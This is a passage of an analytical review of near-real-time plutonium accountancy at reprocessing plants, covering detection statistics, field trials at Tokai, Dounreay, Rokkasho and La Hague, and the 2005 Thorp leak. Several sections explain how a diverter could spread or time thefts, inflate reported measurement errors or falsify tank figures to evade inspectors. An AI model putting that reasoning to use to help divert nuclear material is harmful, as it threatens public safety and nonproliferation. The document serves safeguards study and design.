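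Another task was a feasibility study of near-real-time accountancy. Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) reported its first conclusion in *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*: the proposed scheme would meet the IAEA's goals for quantity and timeliness. They came from the plant's operator, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, and from the IAEA. By then they had extended the work to tests in the plant and to procedures for the IAEA to verify the data.

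Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983), two of whom worked for the IAEA, were more cautious in *Near Real Time Material Accountancy*. They reported that consultants meeting in January 1982 had agreed that testing a series of balances would make detection faster and more sensitive. But they warned that there seemed to be no direct way to measure the plutonium in the separation equipment, and that changes in the amount there could reduce the sensitivity. They also thought that verifying the operator's figures needed much more work.

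A full-scale field test followed between September and December 1985. *An NRTA data processing system*, a report from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, describes the computer system that processed the results. The institute concluded that the system could provide sufficient information under real plant conditions, and improved it based on the test. This finding about the software is useful, but it does not establish how large a loss the balances could detect.

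The operator's results from a 1986 campaign come closer to answering that. *The Second US/FRG Workshop on Near-Real-Time Accounting for Reprocessing Plants* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and Weh, 1988) summarises these results, which T. Nakai of PNC presented at a workshop at Los Alamos in December 1987. The sum of the MUFs over the campaign had a bias of about 1% of the plutonium processed. PNC concluded that it would have detected an abrupt loss of 3.5 kg. It could not distinguish a protracted loss from a slow change in measurement bias, and wanted further study of the biases. The summary does not give the balance interval, the number of balances, the MUF for each balance or the detection probability behind the 3.5 kg figure.

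The result for abrupt loss is good, since 3.5 kg is less than half a significant quantity, but the bias is a more serious problem. At full capacity, Tokai processed fuel containing roughly 900 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% bias would be about 9 kg a year. If the bias made MUF look too small, someone could remove a whole significant quantity in small portions and the accounts would still appear to balance. A bias in the other direction would expose the operator to repeated questions about plutonium that had never left. The plant results therefore only partly supported the 1981 conclusion that the method would meet both the quantity and timeliness goals.

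### Dounreay and the Karlsruhe pilot plant

The British trial took place at a plant in Dounreay, Scotland, that reprocessed fuel from a fast reactor. Such fuel contains much more plutonium than ordinary power reactor fuel. *International safeguards at the Dounreay fast reactor reprocessing plant* reports that inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, were present every day during operation. Between September 1985 and February 1986, the staff processed 32 fuel assemblies containing 350 kg of plutonium. They measured the plutonium in the tanks and inferred the amount in the separation equipment from the equipment's design and operating conditions.

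Terry Jones of Dounreay told the Los Alamos workshop that the method gave early warning of any trend towards a loss or gain, which staff could evaluate immediately. By then Dounreay was using it routinely to monitor the process as well as for safeguards. Patrick (1988), in *The Development of Near Real Time Materials Accountancy*, also considered the method of considerable benefit to the plant operator. An operator that benefits has its own reason to collect good data, which makes frequent balances easier to introduce. Ellis had also argued that the accounting system at Barnwell, which would cost more than $6 million, would pay for itself if it saved about 15 days of shutdown over the life of the plant.

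At the pilot plant in Karlsruhe, the operator used only measurements it needed to run the process. Beedgen applied PROSA's tests to data from several campaigns there and found them useful for detecting anomalies. Like the Dounreay results, this shows that the method could work with radioactive solutions and real operating data. Hakkila and colleagues' summaries of the two trials don't give the probability of detecting a loss of a stated size.

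The discussion at Los Alamos helps explain why PNC had so much trouble with slow losses. D. Sellinschegg of the IAEA reported that systematic errors dominated when the agency compared pairs of measurements. Leaving these errors out of the calculation could cause too many false alarms, but some participants feared that including them would make the tests less sensitive. No one could assume, either, that a systematic error stayed constant for a year, or even for one campaign. A drifting error can produce the same pattern in a series of balances as a small, steady theft. The participants advised finding and correcting systematic errors or, preferably, adopting measurement methods without them.

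### Checking the operator's figures

All these trials relied on readings from the operator. In a real diversion, the operator or the state might be responsible, and either could falsify the data. The Karlsruhe specialists pointed out that an inspector sees the level indicator, not the liquid. At the highest concentration they considered, 50 grams of plutonium per litre, 200 litres of solution contain 10 kg. Someone who removed that much and adjusted the indicator would leave no trace in the balance. The specialists suggested measuring the flow between tanks independently, which would require inspectors to check the pipework during the plant's construction.

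Closing the balance more often gives inspectors more work. Hakkila and colleagues wrote in 1989 that inspectors who verify the stock in the process once a year would have to do so at least monthly. Inspectors could save effort by concentrating on the large tanks, checking the small ones at random, and accepting the operator's estimate for the columns where an error in it made little difference. Accepting the estimate is safe only if the operator cannot remove plutonium within its uncertainty.

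At the 1987 workshop, IAEA staff said they preferred to do verification with IAEA instruments installed in the plant, which would be cheaper and faster but might be less precise. They considered an IAEA laboratory at each plant too expensive, and had set aside the use of the operator's equipment for the time being. The participants concluded that verification probably needed more work than anything else before inspectors could use near-real-time accountancy in international safeguards.

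## Does closing the balance more often make a loss easier to detect?

Closing the balance more often makes a sudden loss much easier to detect, but it doesn't help with a loss spread thinly over the whole year. An inspector who tests every balance as it closes is usually less likely to detect such a loss than one who waits until the end of the year. Avenhaus and Frick proved a first version of this result in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (1974).

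### The one-balance theorem

Avenhaus and Frick described accountancy as a game between an inspector and an operator who may be stealing. The operator wants to remove a total amount M during the year and can split it between n balance periods in any way. The inspector chooses a threshold for each balance, subject to a limit on the probability of at least one false alarm in the year. The guaranteed detection probability for a set of thresholds is the probability of detecting the split that is hardest to detect. Avenhaus and Frick proved that the highest guaranteed probability the inspector can achieve is always greater with one balance for the whole year than with several.

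Their proof covered separate tests on each balance, after an adjustment that makes the balances statistically independent. An inspector might hope to do better by combining the balances, for example in a weighted sum. In 1981 Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, ruled this out for every test with the same false alarm probability. They found that dividing the plant into smaller areas doesn't help either. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, sets out the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

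1. If the inspector knew how the operator had split the loss, the best test would give the most weight to the balances that show that split most clearly.
2. The operator can work out the best test for every split, and so can find the split whose best test is weakest. This split puts more of the loss into the periods that contribute more to the total measurement error. If all the periods are alike, it is close to an even split.
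3. Against that split, the best test gives every balance the same weight, so the inspector simply adds up the MUFs.
4. In the sum, each intermediate inventory appears once as a closing stock and once as an opening stock, and cancels. What remains is the balance for the whole year, as if nobody had taken the inventories in between.

The overall balance responds only to the total loss, so the operator cannot weaken the test by choosing a different split. The result is the formula for a single balance from the first section, with the σ of the overall balance in it:

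**guaranteed detection probability = Φ(M/σ<sub>total</sub> − z)**

Ignoring the intermediate inventories can be the best policy because the information they add is about when a loss happened. A test that uses this information has to be more sensitive to some timings than to others, and an operator who knows the test can choose the timings it is least likely to detect.

Avenhaus and colleagues worked through a case with two balances of five working days each at a large reprocessing plant. The total loss was 19.9 kg of plutonium and the overall false alarm probability was 5%:

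| Test | Half lost in each week | All lost in the second week |
|---|---|---|
| One balance over both weeks | 95% | 95% |
| Running total, tested after each week | 94% | 93% |
| Separate test each week, on adjusted balances | 88% | 99.9% |

The separate weekly tests are seven percentage points less likely than the overall balance to detect a loss that the operator splits evenly between the two weeks, and nearly five points more likely to detect one that all occurs in the second week. The running total is only a point or two less likely to detect a loss than the overall balance, and it can raise an alarm after the first week. These differences are small with only two balances but become very large with dozens.

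The theorem concerns only the chance of detecting a loss. Sandia National Laboratories points out that more frequent closings can still help establish when and where the material went.

### How many closings give the earliest detection?

Avenhaus and Frick also calculated the expected detection time, the average time until a balance first exceeds its threshold. More closings allow an earlier alarm but make any alarm less likely, so this time is shortest at an intermediate number of closings.

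The paper's data came from a plant where σ was about 8 kg for a whole year and the inventories were easy to measure. The following figures are recalculated from the paper's inputs for a loss of 32 kg, split evenly over the year, with an overall false alarm probability of 5%. An undetected loss counts as if the alarm had come one period after the end of the year, which is one of the paper's two definitions.

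| Closings per year | Detection probability | Expected detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 12.1 months |
| 2 | 97% | 7.3 months |
| 3 | 93% | 6.7 months |
| 4 | 88% | 6.8 months |
| 6 | 79% | 7.3 months |
| 12 | 58% | 8.7 months |

With monthly closings, the inspector would miss the loss in about two years out of five and would wait longer on average than with three closings a year. Avenhaus and Frick's other definition averages only over detected losses. Under that definition, the average time is shortest at about six closings a year, at 5.6 months, and hardly changes with more. This makes frequent closing look better than it is, because it ignores undetected losses, which become more common as the number of closings increases.

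The paper proposed setting a minimum detection probability and then taking as many inventories as that minimum allows, rather than minimising the expected time. In the example, an inspector could close the balance twice a year with a 95% minimum, or three times with a 90% minimum. This rule gives detection probability priority over speed, which apparently matched the IAEA's view at the time. Avenhaus quotes a 1981 statement by Shea and colleagues that IAEA safeguards never gave timeliness the same importance as sensitivity.

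Avenhaus and Frick proved that a single balance period gives a higher detection probability than any larger number of periods. They could not prove that every additional closing lowers the probability, though their numerical results suggested that it does. Under some simplifying assumptions, including equal measurement error at every inventory, they showed that the detection probability eventually falls to the false alarm probability as closings are added. At that point the tests are no more likely to give an alarm when material is missing than when it isn't.

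### How σ changes with the interval

A running reprocessing plant does not have the very accurate inventories of the example above. Avenhaus and colleagues used the Karlsruhe reference plant, but assumed about 450 kg of plutonium in the process. Staff measure this stock with a random error of 0.5% to 1%. Three batches of dissolved fuel, each containing 16.7 kg of plutonium, arrive each working day and are measured with random and systematic errors of 1% each. The product measurements are more accurate, with random and systematic errors of 0.2% each.

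Nobody recalibrates the instruments during the period, so the systematic errors cancel in the stock and add up in the transfers. For a balance interval of T working days, the variance of MUF (the square of σ) is then:

**σ² = 8.95 + 0.0915T + 0.2645T² kg²**

This formula is an interpolation from the published error figures, made for this comparison. Avenhaus and colleagues print the results only for particular periods, including 4.0 kg for five days and 154 kg for 300 days, and the formula reproduces both. The rest of the table follows from it, with a 5% false alarm probability for each balance:

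| Interval (working days) | σ | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting 8 kg taken within one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 kg | 10 kg | 84% |
| 5 | 4.0 kg | 13 kg | 64% |
| 20 | 10.8 kg | 36 kg | 18% |
| 60 | 31 kg | 102 kg | 8% |
| 300 | 154 kg | 508 kg | 6% |

The first term of the formula comes from the two inventories and doesn't shrink as the interval gets shorter, so σ can't fall below 3.0 kg. Even if the staff closed the balance every hour, a loss would have to be almost 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, to have a 95% chance of detection in a single balance. Only better measurements of the stock would lower this minimum σ, and most of the error in the stock comes from the 197 kg at the front end of the process.

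The second term is the random error in the transfers, which never contributes much to σ. The third is their systematic error, which exceeds the inventory term once the interval is longer than about six working days. At shorter intervals, closing the balance more often lowers σ only slightly. Closing it every day instead of every five days takes five times as many inventories and lowers σ by less than a quarter. As the interval grows beyond six days, σ soon increases almost in proportion to it. For a working year of 200 days, the formula gives 103 kg, about twice what Küchle estimated for the flows at a plant of this size, because Avenhaus and colleagues assumed a larger systematic error in the input measurement.

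Recalibration has a far larger effect on the detection of slow losses than the choice of balance interval. If the staff recalibrated every instrument every five days, and each calibration had an independent error, the systematic errors would partly cancel over time, as random errors do. Avenhaus and colleagues calculate that σ for the 300 days would fall from 154 kg to 20.8 kg, and the loss detectable with 95% probability from 508 kg to 68 kg, still using a single balance at the end. But if the staff used the same faulty reference standard each time, its error would persist through the whole period.

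By the 1985 study's own formula, the loss detectable with 50% probability in a five-day balance is 1.645 × 4.0, or 6.6 kg. The study gives 1.8 kg, which is probably a slip, since a loss that small would cause an alarm only about 12% of the time. Its figure of 13.2 kg for 95% detection is right.

### The cost of testing every balance

Every row of the table allows a 5% false alarm probability per balance, so daily closing, which looks best there, also produces more false alarms than less frequent closing. With 52 weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%, if the tests are independent. An inspector would see two or three a year on average. Avenhaus notes that the expected number of balances up to the first false alarm is one divided by the false alarm probability, so an inspector testing weekly at 5% would wait an average of 20 weeks for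 the first one.

Successive balances at a real plant aren't independent, because the closing inventory of one is the opening inventory of the next, and a systematic error pushes all of them in the same direction. False alarms would therefore tend to come in clusters, and more years would pass without any. An operator with a badly calibrated input tank might face several in a row.

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year, the inspector has to reduce it to about 0.1% for each weekly test. The threshold then rises from 1.645σ to about 3.1σ, and the loss detectable with 95% probability in one week's balance rises from 3.3σ to 4.7σ. At the reference plant, that is an increase from 13 kg to 19 kg.

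The 300 days of the Karlsruhe study contain 60 five-day balances. Raising the alarm threshold so that the whole series has only a 5% false alarm probability lowers the chance that the balance for the week of the theft reveals a loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) from 64% to about 13%, compared with 6% for the single 300-day balance. The advantage of weekly balances is much greater for larger sudden losses. Even with the higher threshold, a weekly balance would reveal a loss of 20 kg in a single week about 97% of the time, compared with about 7% for the 300-day balance.

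### What simulations of 60 balances found

Statisticians have devised sequential tests to extract more information from a series of balances. Such a test can give an alarm after any balance; if it doesn't, the inspector waits for the next one. The simplest version tests each MUF separately. Another tests the running total since the start, which works better for slow losses, although Avenhaus and Spannagel (1997), in *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors*, point out that separate tests are better for identifying the period in which a sudden loss occurred. Page's test, which comes from industrial quality control, also keeps a running total but restarts it when the evidence points away from a loss. An analyst can apply any of these tests to the original MUFs or first subtract from each MUF the value predicted from earlier balances. Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision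 Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, identified the best procedure for a fixed period but offered only a general framework for a series with no fixed end, so the choice among these tests depends largely on simulation.

Avenhaus and colleagues simulated several of them on 60 five-day balances, with constant systematic errors and an overall false alarm probability of 5%. The last column of this table gives their results for Page's test on adjusted balances, which did best against most of the irregular losses:

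| Loss | One overall balance | Page's test on adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 5% |
| 50 kg, evenly over 40 of the 60 periods | 9% | 96% to 99.9% |
| 50 kg, in two blocks of six periods | 9% | 99.9% |
| 500 kg, evenly over all 60 periods | 94.5% | 26% |

The same 50 kg is almost undetectable when the operator spreads the removal over all the periods, but almost certain to cause an alarm when the operator takes it in 12 of them. The difference comes from the adjustment. If each of the first 20 balances comes out about 2 kg short, the adjustment predicts another 2 kg shortage in the next one. This is the right response to a systematic error, which would otherwise swamp the test. But an operator who takes the same amount every week from the beginning produces the same pattern, and the adjustment removes most of that loss from the test as well. So the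 test detects changes in the rate of loss. In the last row, the operator removes more than 60 significant quantities, and the test misses the loss about three times out of four.

The choice of test matters as much as the pattern of loss. The running total of the original MUFs gave an alarm only 6% to 9% of the time for the 50 kg taken in 12 periods, but 90% of the time for the 500 kg taken evenly.

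Running all the available tests at once would raise the false alarm rate. Avenhaus and colleagues suggest using two, one based on the running total and one on the adjusted balances, and dividing the permitted false alarm probability between them. If the inspector keeps a single overall balance and gives it half of the 5%, its chance of detecting the 500 kg falls only from 94.5% to about 90%, by the formula above. The other half goes to the adjusted test, which is very good at detecting irregular losses. However, the adjusted test requires knowing exactly how the measurement errors in different balances are related, and Avenhaus and colleagues wanted more work on what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

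The study's text and table seem to disagree on how quickly losses are detected. For the losses in two blocks, the text gives an average delay of 10 to 14 balance periods after the first loss. The table gives average alarm times of about 14 periods when the losses begin in period 10, 22 to 24 when they begin in period 20, and 32 to 34 when they begin in period 30. These times appear to run from the start of the series, which would make the delay only about two to five periods. The shorter delay is more likely to be right, since it also fits the study's comment on its graphs that the tests detect such losses immediately. Even so, at a little over 4 kg a period, the thief would have roughly 8 to 20 kg by the time of the alarm.

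A steady loss from the beginning gave a much worse result. When the operator took 50 kg evenly over the first 40 weekly periods, Page's test raised its alarm at about the 50th balance on average, about ten weeks after the loss had ended. The tests could not detect the loss while it was going on, and reacted only when it stopped, because the MUFs then changed.

### Where the reported gains came from

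Some of the Karlsruhe researchers nevertheless reported that near-real-time accountancy improved detection sensitivity over annual balances by a factor of 10 to 20 (Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis, 1985, *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*). They simulated a plant that processed 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and closed a balance every ten working days. Page's test on adjusted balances detected 17 kg taken in a single period with 95% probability, and 28 kg spread evenly over 20 periods. With an annual balance, they wrote, a loss would have to exceed 350 kg to be detected.

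This result is consistent with the theorem, even though 28 kg spread over a year is just the kind of loss that frequent closing should not help detect. The theorem assumes that the operator may steal in any of the periods under test, but here the operator could steal in only half of them. Each simulation ran for 40 balance periods, or two working years, and the first 20 were free of losses. The inspector's test used that first year to estimate the systematic error of the instruments and subtract it from the second.

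A rough calculation with the error figures of Avenhaus and colleagues shows how much the loss-free year is worth. A single annual balance at the reference plant has a σ of 103 kg, so it detects a loss of about 340 kg with 95% probability, close to the figure that Gupta and colleagues give. Now suppose that the inspector has two annual balances, knows that nothing went missing in the first year, and subtracts the first MUF from the second. If the throughput and the systematic errors are the same in both years, those errors cancel. The remaining error comes from the three inventories, with the middle one counted twice, and from the random errors in 400 days of transfers:

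**σ² = 6 × 4.48 + 400 × 0.0915 ≈ 63 kg², so σ ≈ 8 kg**

Two annual balances can then detect a loss of about 26 kg with 95% probability, which is slightly better than the 28 kg from the simulations. So nearly all of the improvement for a slow loss comes from knowing that one year was clean and assuming that the instruments did not change, rather than from closing the balance every ten days. Closing that often does help detect a sudden loss. The two annual balances would detect a sudden loss of 17 kg about 69% of the time, compared with 95% in the simulations.

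*Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses*, another Karlsruhe report, states that the analyst can allow for constant systematic errors and monitor longer periods effectively if stricter surveillance can ensure that nothing goes missing during an interval before the period under test. Such surveillance would be independent evidence, but Gupta and colleagues relied on something weaker. They argued that loss-free periods are the normal case, because the IAEA had stated every year since 1977 that it had no indication of a diversion at the plants it inspected. But if an annual balance can miss 300 kg, a year without an alarm doesn't establish that nothing was lost. If an operator had been stealing steadily since before the first balance, the baseline would already include the theft.

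The other assumption, that systematic error stays constant, is just as doubtful. The specialists who met at Los Alamos in 1987 were unwilling to assume this for even one campaign. If the error drifts between the loss-free year and the next, the subtraction doesn't remove all of it. A drift of 0.1% in the input measurement would shift the reference plant's annual balance by 10 kg. Gupta and colleagues accepted that results from a real plant might be worse than the simulated ones, but did not expect the basic advantage to disappear. They also found that the test could become less sensitive if the operator removed material in one period and returned part of it in a later one.

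The Karlsruhe workshop had earlier found direct evidence that closing the balance too often can make a loss harder to detect. Gupta reports simulations in which an operator diverted 30 kg over 10 to 200 days. When the operator diverted the material within 30 days, the detection probability was above 95%. For longer diversions, closing the balance every ten days instead of daily raised the detection probability from about 25% to 78%.

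This is what one would expect from the theorem. A loss of 30 kg over 200 days is 0.15 kg a day, while a daily balance has an inventory error of about 3 kg. A ten-day balance has the same inventory error but contains 1.5 kg of the loss. The inspector also makes only a tenth as many tests, so each can have a higher false alarm probability within the same overall limit. However, the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the longer interval. The diversion began after 21 loss-free periods. If that number was the same for both intervals, the inspector had 210 days to learn the systematic error with ten-day balances and only 21 with daily ones.

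The simulations by Gupta and colleagues also give an idea of how much time frequent closing saves. Ten-day balances would detect a sudden loss of 25 kg within three weeks, with a probability above 99%. For a slow loss near the limit of detection, they saved little time. The probability of detecting a loss of 28 kg spread over the year reached 95% only at the last of the 20 balances. For 30 kg, it reached 95% at the 18th, just 20 working days before the end of the year.

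## How have frequent balances worked in routine use?

Inspectors at working plants close balances about once a month, less often than most of the trials and simulations assumed, and they don't rely on those balances alone. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, the IAEA combines checks at four different intervals. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) and *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues, 2015) describe these checks. Shirley Johnson, who co-wrote the first paper, had headed the agency's Rokkasho project.

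| Check | Interval | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tank readings, cameras and seals | Continuous | To show whether the plant is running as the operator has declared |
| Samples from a few tanks chosen at random | About ten days | To verify the operator's figures for the stock in the process |
| Interim balance while the plant runs | One month | To detect an abrupt loss |
| Shutdown, clean-out and full inventory | One year | To measure the total loss over the year |

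The yearly balance gives the best chance of detecting a slow, steady loss, for the reason Avenhaus and Frick proved. The monthly balance is meant to catch sudden losses, but it is weak at detecting the loss of enough plutonium for a single bomb. With the error figures for the Karlsruhe reference plant, a balance over 20 working days would detect a theft of 8 kg only 18% of the time. The continuous checks have to make up for this weakness.

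### Monthly balances at Tokai

The IAEA introduced near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) at four plants on the Tokai site because it did not think ordinary accountancy could give high confidence of timely detection there. By the dates in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (Richet, 2014), the agency began in 1999 with the fuel plant where 69 kg of unaccounted-for plutonium had built up by 1994. It added the reprocessing plant in 2000, an older fuel plant in 2007 and, in 2014, the plant that converts plutonium solution to powder.

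Ehinger and Johnson date the method's start at the reprocessing plant to 1991. The IAEA paper *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants* gives a similar date, late 1990. Richet's date may refer to a later version of the system. Whichever date is right, routine use began more than a decade after the first studies at Tokai in 1978.

When the reprocessing plant was running, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts and sent more for the monthly inventory. The operator chose a cut-off time when as much plutonium as possible was in calibrated tanks and as little as possible was in the separation equipment. It then had to declare its whole stock at that moment, although the solution kept moving. The inspectors had limited time to check the figures, and used the continuous tank readings to track solution that had moved since the cut-off.

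Ehinger and Johnson report that this gave a more timely evaluation of the monthly MUF, but that the software was hard for inspectors to use and its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. They do not say how many alarms there were or how many were false. A major problem was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors.

Without those figures, an inspector cannot set an alarm threshold properly. Suppose the operator reports a σ of 4 kg and the inspector sets the threshold for a 5% false alarm probability. If σ is really 6 kg, the actual probability is 14%. Overstating σ is more dangerous. If the operator reports 6 kg when σ is really 4 kg, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss falls from 64% to 32%. An operator planning a theft would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its measurement errors.

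At the Karlsruhe pilot plant, which ran from 1971 to 1990, paper charts continuously recorded the levels in 25 tanks. Inspectors copied events from the charts by hand and several times used these records to resolve discrepancies or confirm what the operator had declared. The charts belonged to the operator, but falsifying them would have meant altering several recorders consistently, by hand. Ehinger and Johnson found the old plant easier to understand than its modern successors in one respect, because an inspector could see at a glance from the charts what was going on.

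### Rokkasho

Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. That is roughly eight times Tokai's capacity. According to Ehinger and Johnson, safeguards staff always recognised that measurements at a plant of this size could not statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity. The IAEA therefore added other measures to check that the plant was operating as declared.

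The ten-day interval has more to do with the limits of the sampling equipment than with statistics. An automatic system draws samples from the tanks and sends them through pneumatic tubes to the laboratory, but it can sample only a few tanks at once. Inspectors could not take enough random samples at the monthly cut-off to verify the stock, so the IAEA decided to take fewer samples at a time, three times a month.

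In an invented example, inspectors can sample five of 25 tanks at each visit, which gives them a 20% chance of picking the one tank whose figures the operator has falsified. Over three visits in a month, the chance rises to 49%, provided that the falsification lasts all month. If the operator falsifies the figures only for the monthly cut-off, the chance stays at 20%.

Closing balances more often than every ten days would be difficult. Cipiti and colleagues note that the tank for the plutonium product has a five-day cycle, and the laboratory then needs time to analyse the sample. A daily balance that used these precise measurements would be at least five days late.

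The stock in the separation equipment was as troublesome as it had been in the trials. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, built scale models of the pulsed columns and the plutonium evaporator to develop formulas for how much they hold. It also built a full-size copy of the tank where staff measure the incoming fuel solution. Even so, commissioning revealed that sheaths around the measuring tubes in the real tank trapped air bubbles, which made the pressure readings wrong. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Uncorrected, the fault would have put a systematic error into every balance, however often the staff closed it.

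The IAEA and its partners installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Inspectors helped calibrate just under 100 tanks. Reviewing the camera images takes so much time that Ehinger and Johnson recommend using fewer cameras in future. They also advise that the inspectors, the state and the operator each have their own instruments wherever possible, because proving that shared equipment had not been tampered with was difficult and expensive.

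Rokkasho has not yet used near-real-time accountancy in sustained commercial operation. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, expected the plant to open in 2016. In August 2024 Japan Nuclear Fuel postponed the plant's completion again, to the financial year that ends in March 2027. On that timetable, the plant could not finish its first full year of commercial operation before 2027.

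### La Hague's running total

*Safeguarding a reprocessing plant with the method of cumulated flux*, a 1987 conference paper, describes a method developed at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague that gives a daily figure for the plutonium in the process area without measuring the stock there. The operator measures all the plutonium that enters or leaves the area and keeps a running total of the difference, which is the amount that should be there according to the records. Each day, inspectors can compare this total with the amount that the plant should contain according to its design.

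Suppose a process area normally holds 100 kg of plutonium and someone removes 0.5 kg a day. The area still holds 100 kg, because 0.5 kg less product comes out each day than should. But the recorded stock grows by the 0.5 kg a day that went in and did not come out as product, reaching 110 kg after 20 days. If that is more than the equipment could plausibly contain, the inspectors have a reason to investigate.

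The comparison involves no physical inventory, so it doesn't close a balance. It takes little effort and can be done daily, but it can only detect a loss larger than the normal variation in the stock. At the Karlsruhe reference plant, with 555 kg in the process, a 10% variation would hide a loss of 55 kg. Measuring the tanks reduced the uncertainty in the stock to about 6 kg. A small measurement bias at either end would also accumulate and look like a slow theft. The method therefore suits a plant that runs very steadily, and it still needs a periodic clean-out to establish how much material is present.

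The French operator was already using the method routinely for management when the paper appeared. At the plant, Euratom inspectors can also get independent analyses in near real time from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

### The leak at Thorp

The best-documented large loss at a plant with NRTA was an accidental leak at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (Thorp) at Sellafield, in north-west England. Thorp opened in 1994. While it was being built, Foulkes explained in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy* that its original operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), had adopted NRTA for its own purposes because the process contained so much plutonium. In 2001 officials from BNFL and Euratom described the system as "fully operational". In April 2005 staff found 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel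 on the floor of a sealed cell, where it had been collecting for at least eight months.

The solution leaked from a broken pipe above one of two accountancy tanks, in which staff measured the uranium and plutonium in each batch of dissolved fuel. The tanks hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh them, and they swayed when jets stirred the contents. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) explains that engineers had removed the blocks that limited this movement, because they feared the load the blocks would put on the cell walls in an earthquake. From 1996 the operators stirred the tanks for longer, and also when the tanks were only partly full, to see whether this would make the accountancy more accurate. The extra movement eventually broke the pipe through metal fatigue.

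The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reconstructed the sequence from the operator's inquiry. The percentages in this table are shipper-receiver differences, which compare the amount of material in the fuel according to reactor records with the amount Thorp measured after dissolving it. The normal range was ±0.45%.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–August 2004 | The leak probably begins. The difference for a batch of work that ended on 3 August is 0.59%. |
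| 28 August 2004 | A sample from the sump, the low point where leaks collect, contains 50 grams of uranium per litre. |
| November 2004 | A sample from the cell's other sump contains 9 grams per litre. |
| 15 January 2005 | The leak suddenly gets much worse. The sump level rises by 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C. |
| February 2005 | Another sump sample contains 61 grams per litre. |
| 17 March 2005 | The difference for work that ended on 29 January comes out at 3%. |
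| 22 March 2005 | Safeguards staff meet and put the result down to a calculation error. |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final figures for two other batches of work show differences of 3.9% and 9%. |
| 19–20 April 2005 | The plant shuts down, and a camera finds the solution. |

The solution contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Livens and Bodel in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. That much plutonium is 20 significant quantities. Lyman cites an earlier estimate of 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. All of the solution stayed inside the cell, and the operator later pumped it back into tanks. Thorp did not receive permission to restart until January 2007.

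Accountancy revealed the leak, but slowly. Staff calculated the shipper-receiver difference once per campaign, meaning the reprocessing of one customer's fuel. The campaign in which the pipe broke lasted 20 weeks, and staff got the figure 47 days after the campaign ended. Livens and Bodel say that the calculations could take over a month. *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2005), a critical review commissioned by the environmental group Greenpeace International, found that staff often completed the safeguards paperwork long after a batch had passed through the entire plant, sometimes months later.

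The instruments meant to detect leaks should have been much faster, since the plant's safety case assumed that staff would find any leak in this cell within a few days. But the gauge in the sump had indicated a low level more than 100 times in the eight months to March 2005, and staff were used to ignoring it. When the camera found the solution in April, the gauge was stuck at a normal level. The uranium result from August reached the site by fax because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it into the system until after the discovery. Several attempts to take further samples failed, and often no one tried again. Livens and Bodel add that the teams were unsure who was responsible for checking the results.

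These failures stemmed from a belief that the plant could not leak. Staff thought it was new and very well built, and expected the sump alarm to warn them of any major leak, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). So when the accounts showed a 3% difference, even the safeguards staff suspected a calculation error. Operations managers did not know that the safeguards staff were growing concerned until the April figures arrived. A camera inspection was requested on 15 April, to be done over the weekend. Operations managers did not know why it was needed, thought it was too much work for the shift team, and postponed it.

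### Did NRTA cover the broken pipe?

The leak at Thorp was in the pipe that fed the accountancy tank, so the dissolved plutonium escaped before anyone measured it. Burrows and colleagues write that the amounts measured in that tank formed the basis of accountancy in the rest of the plant, and that the front end and the chemical separation area were separate material balance areas. They do not say where the near-real-time balances began. If they began at the accountancy tank, as the layout suggests, the leak could not have affected them, because the missing solution was never recorded as a receipt.

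This could also explain why BNFL's review after the leak stated that its accountancy system was not designed to track material in anything closer to real time. Lyman found this baffling given the 2001 statement, and concluded that the earlier claim had been a bluff. But the system could have been fully operational in the separation area while nothing similar existed at the front end. If so, BNFL's description of NRTA as operating "in" Thorp was misleading about its coverage but not necessarily false.

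Thorp therefore shows how little frequent balances help outside the area they cover, but not that they failed to detect a loss within it. Euratom's inspectors aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month, and they ran their own tests on process data. Lyman found no indication that they noticed the leak any sooner than the operator did.

A shorter interval between balances at the front end would have shortened part of the delay. From 15 January, when the leak became much worse, 61 days passed before the first clear accountancy figure, and another 34 before the camera found the leaked solution. A difference of several per cent is so far outside the normal range that a weekly comparison would probably have revealed it within a few weeks of the break. The interval did not cause the 34-day delay. Staff already had the figure but did not believe it, and they might not have believed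 more frequent figures either.

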